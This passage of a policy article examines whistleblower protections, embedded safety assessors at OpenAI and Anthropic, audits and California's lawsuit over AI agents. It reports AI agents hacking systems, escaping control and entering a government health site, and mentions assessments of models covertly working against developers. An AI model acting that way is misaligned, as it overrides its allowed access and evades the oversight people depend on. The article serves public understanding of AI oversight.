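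New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects current and former employees and some contractors from retaliation if they report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal. The Illinois Whistleblower Act has covered similar dangers since January 2025. These general laws set no threshold of 50 casualties, so they may protect a worried engineer better than the part of SB 53 written for AI companies.

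Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect people nationwide who report that AI poses a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, and stop employers from making them sign those rights away. They could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, go to a federal court. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

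### What a stock market listing adds

Staff at listed companies have further protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at Enron. The act forbids retaliation against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. It also requires the board's audit committee to take confidential, anonymous complaints about accounting. Staff at Alphabet and Meta already had these rights when Anthropic's staff gained them with the company's listing in November 2026. OpenAI's staff will not have them until it lists.

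Securities laws protect investors, so a safety problem counts only if the company has misled shareholders about it. If Anthropic told investors that it tests every model before release and an engineer knew that it had skipped one, the engineer could report a possible fraud. If the company had never mentioned the test to investors, it would be hard to treat the same omission as a securities violation. A stock market listing therefore helps most when a company has described its safety practices to shareholders in detail, and lawyers may respond by making those descriptions vaguer.

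Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, people who report to the SEC can also receive 10 to 30 per cent of a penalty if it exceeds $1 million. This applies to reports about private companies too, but listed companies tell investors far more and so make more statements that could turn out to be false.

### Who and what remains unprotected

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects an employee who goes straight to a journalist. SB 53's special protection does not cover contractors, who do much of the industry's testing. An ordinary engineer who sees a serious but legal danger has less protection than a colleague on the risk team. Foreign staff on the common H-1B visa face an added risk, because they usually have only 60 days to find another employer after losing a job.

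The California laws also do not list outside assessors among the people an employee may tell. METR is a nonprofit, not an authority, so an engineer who told it about the skipped test without permission would probably have no protection. Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed safety researchers, says OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he received no details and nothing in writing, and he said "talking to METR was my job".

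OpenAI says its investigation found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the fired researchers had described, and that it forgives good-faith mistakes (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that the company accused them of passing material to an outside safety organisation. In their letter, the researchers said that Mikita Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders could not judge whether he removed enough without seeing the material.

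A similar dispute followed OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* could not establish what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a document about safety planning with three outside researchers, after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said the company had reprimanded him for sending directors a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. If a written rule had separated facts about compliance from training methods and security details, the researchers would have known in advance what they could share, though the rule would not have settled either dispute.

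### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor works inside a developer and can examine its systems and records as well as its finished models. In September 2026 Altman promised such assessors "employee-like access". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November and said the programme supported its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms at length.

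| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; a broader review of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned in 2027; no public results on models used only inside the company |
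| Goodfire | Models' inner workings during training, to find and correct faults | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can see relevant code, data, training results and intermediate versions of models, and may suggest people to interview. OpenAI can refuse information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad. Apollo can publish its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove the confidential evidence behind them, but Apollo may then explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its own limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

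Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer told Apollo about a skipped test, Apollo would have to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. OpenAI could decline, and Apollo could then report that it had declined. Readers would learn that Apollo had an unanswered question, but perhaps not what it was. Publicity is Apollo's main remedy when the two sides disagree, so its influence depends on how much OpenAI minds an unfavorable note in a published report.

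If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That would deter employees who want to speak in confidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, notes that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

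thezvi sees a more basic problem, which is that he finds no assessment of whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The assessors study how models behave and how well OpenAI can detect misbehaviour. Those questions are important, but the skipped test would fall outside the assessors' work unless they came across it. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible organisations without being forced to choose any.

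Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine has a conflict of interest too, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. Past and possible future business creates subtler conflicts. Apollo has done several joint studies with OpenAI. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests independence, but an assessor that a developer might buy still has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

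Time limits can restrict an investigation as much as secrecy can. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in six eight-hour days, each researcher would have had to get through nearly 500 an hour. Mother Jones reports that they gave much of the work to AI agents, and that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, described these agents' analysis as often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident".

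*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends a stronger arrangement, with continuous access for assessors, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. An assessor who found a skipped test would then know whom to tell before the release, such as the board's safety committee. OpenAI's pilots would need to last longer and produce more frequent reports to meet that standard.

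### Anthropic's version, and formal audits

The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic promised to let evaluators such as METR study its models and check whether it follows its safety commitments. OpenAI's programme does not cover compliance with such commitments. At Anthropic, METR's work could therefore include checking whether the company had skipped a test. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic could narrow it if the findings became too damaging.

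Outside reviewers who are given access may still not be free to publish what they find. After the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the two organisations could not independently disclose what it had removed, according to The Straits Times. Apollo's right to describe redactions improves on those terms.

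In an audit, unlike these assessments, the auditor compares records with a fixed standard and gives an opinion on whether the company has met it. An auditor would be well suited to checking whether staff ran a promised test. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that SB 53 requires no independent audit, but that OpenAI asked California's governor to add this requirement after the Hugging Face attack. Some federal legislators want to make audits compulsory for the most powerful models. Financial auditors also depend on fees from the companies they check, but a public body inspects their work and can penalise them. AI auditors would need similar oversight before their opinions deserved the same trust.

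### Investigators who can demand documents

Officials can require a company to hand over records that it would never give an assessor. California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI the same month. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses the company of stonewalling. According to The Vanguard USA, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says that it has engaged constructively and will continue to. Companies often negotiate the scope of a subpoena for months, so a thin early answer does not prove obstruction, but it shows that even a legal demand can be slow to produce records.

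California wants a court to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, and to impose penalties (Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). If the case reaches trial, it may also make public evidence that no assessor could publish. Zico Kolter's testimony about the safety committee's delays became public in this way. Judges can seal trade secrets while letting the rest of a document into the record, so the judge, rather than the company, makes the final decision about what stays secret.

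California's Attorney General said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* in TheWrap. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from both companies on 14 October about safety incidents and safeguards. Federal law exempts companies' responses to such demands from public records requests, so the commission can read sensitive material without exposing it to rivals.

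Investigators can ask only about what they suspect. Hindustan Times reports that developers have often disclosed escaped agents weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. According to Global News, Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to say that one of its agents had entered a government health site in June. On 16 September OpenAI adopted a disclosure policy that favours openness "even when significance is uncertain". Signatories of the EU's Code must already report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days and explain its causes later.

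### The case for confidentiality

The Straits Times reports that developers fear assessors could carry proprietary information to rivals. The fear is reasonable in a small field where a researcher may assess one developer and work for another the next year. Secrecy also keeps dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. OpenAI says its researchers need "a high degree of trust" in one another. Staff may write less frankly about a model's faults if they expect outsiders to read every draft.

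Openness can also hurt a company in court. In its complaint against OpenAI, California cites what it describes as the company's own admissions about escaped agents. A developer that had looked less carefully might have had fewer incidents to admit. If regulators punish the companies that disclose most, others will record less. Lower penalties for prompt disclosure and higher penalties for concealment would reduce this problem.

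Critics answer that companies use real secrets to justify withholding much else. OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "protect against blind spots", but an assessor who sees only what the company selects may share those blind spots. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly, according to Boise State Public Radio. METR said in October that assessors should ideally have access to code and systems comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Escorts, company devices and confidentiality agreements already limit what an assessor could take to a rival, as OpenAI's summer review showed.

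Companies' arguments for secrecy are strong for model weights and reasonable for training methods, but they barely apply to facts about compliance. With each release, a developer could publish a one-page record listing every promised test, whether staff had run it on the final version, the date, and the title of the person who approved any exception. Rivals would learn almost nothing useful from it, and an employee who knew that an entry was false could report that specific entry. A company could still list a poor test as completed, so an assessor would have to examine some of the tests themselves.
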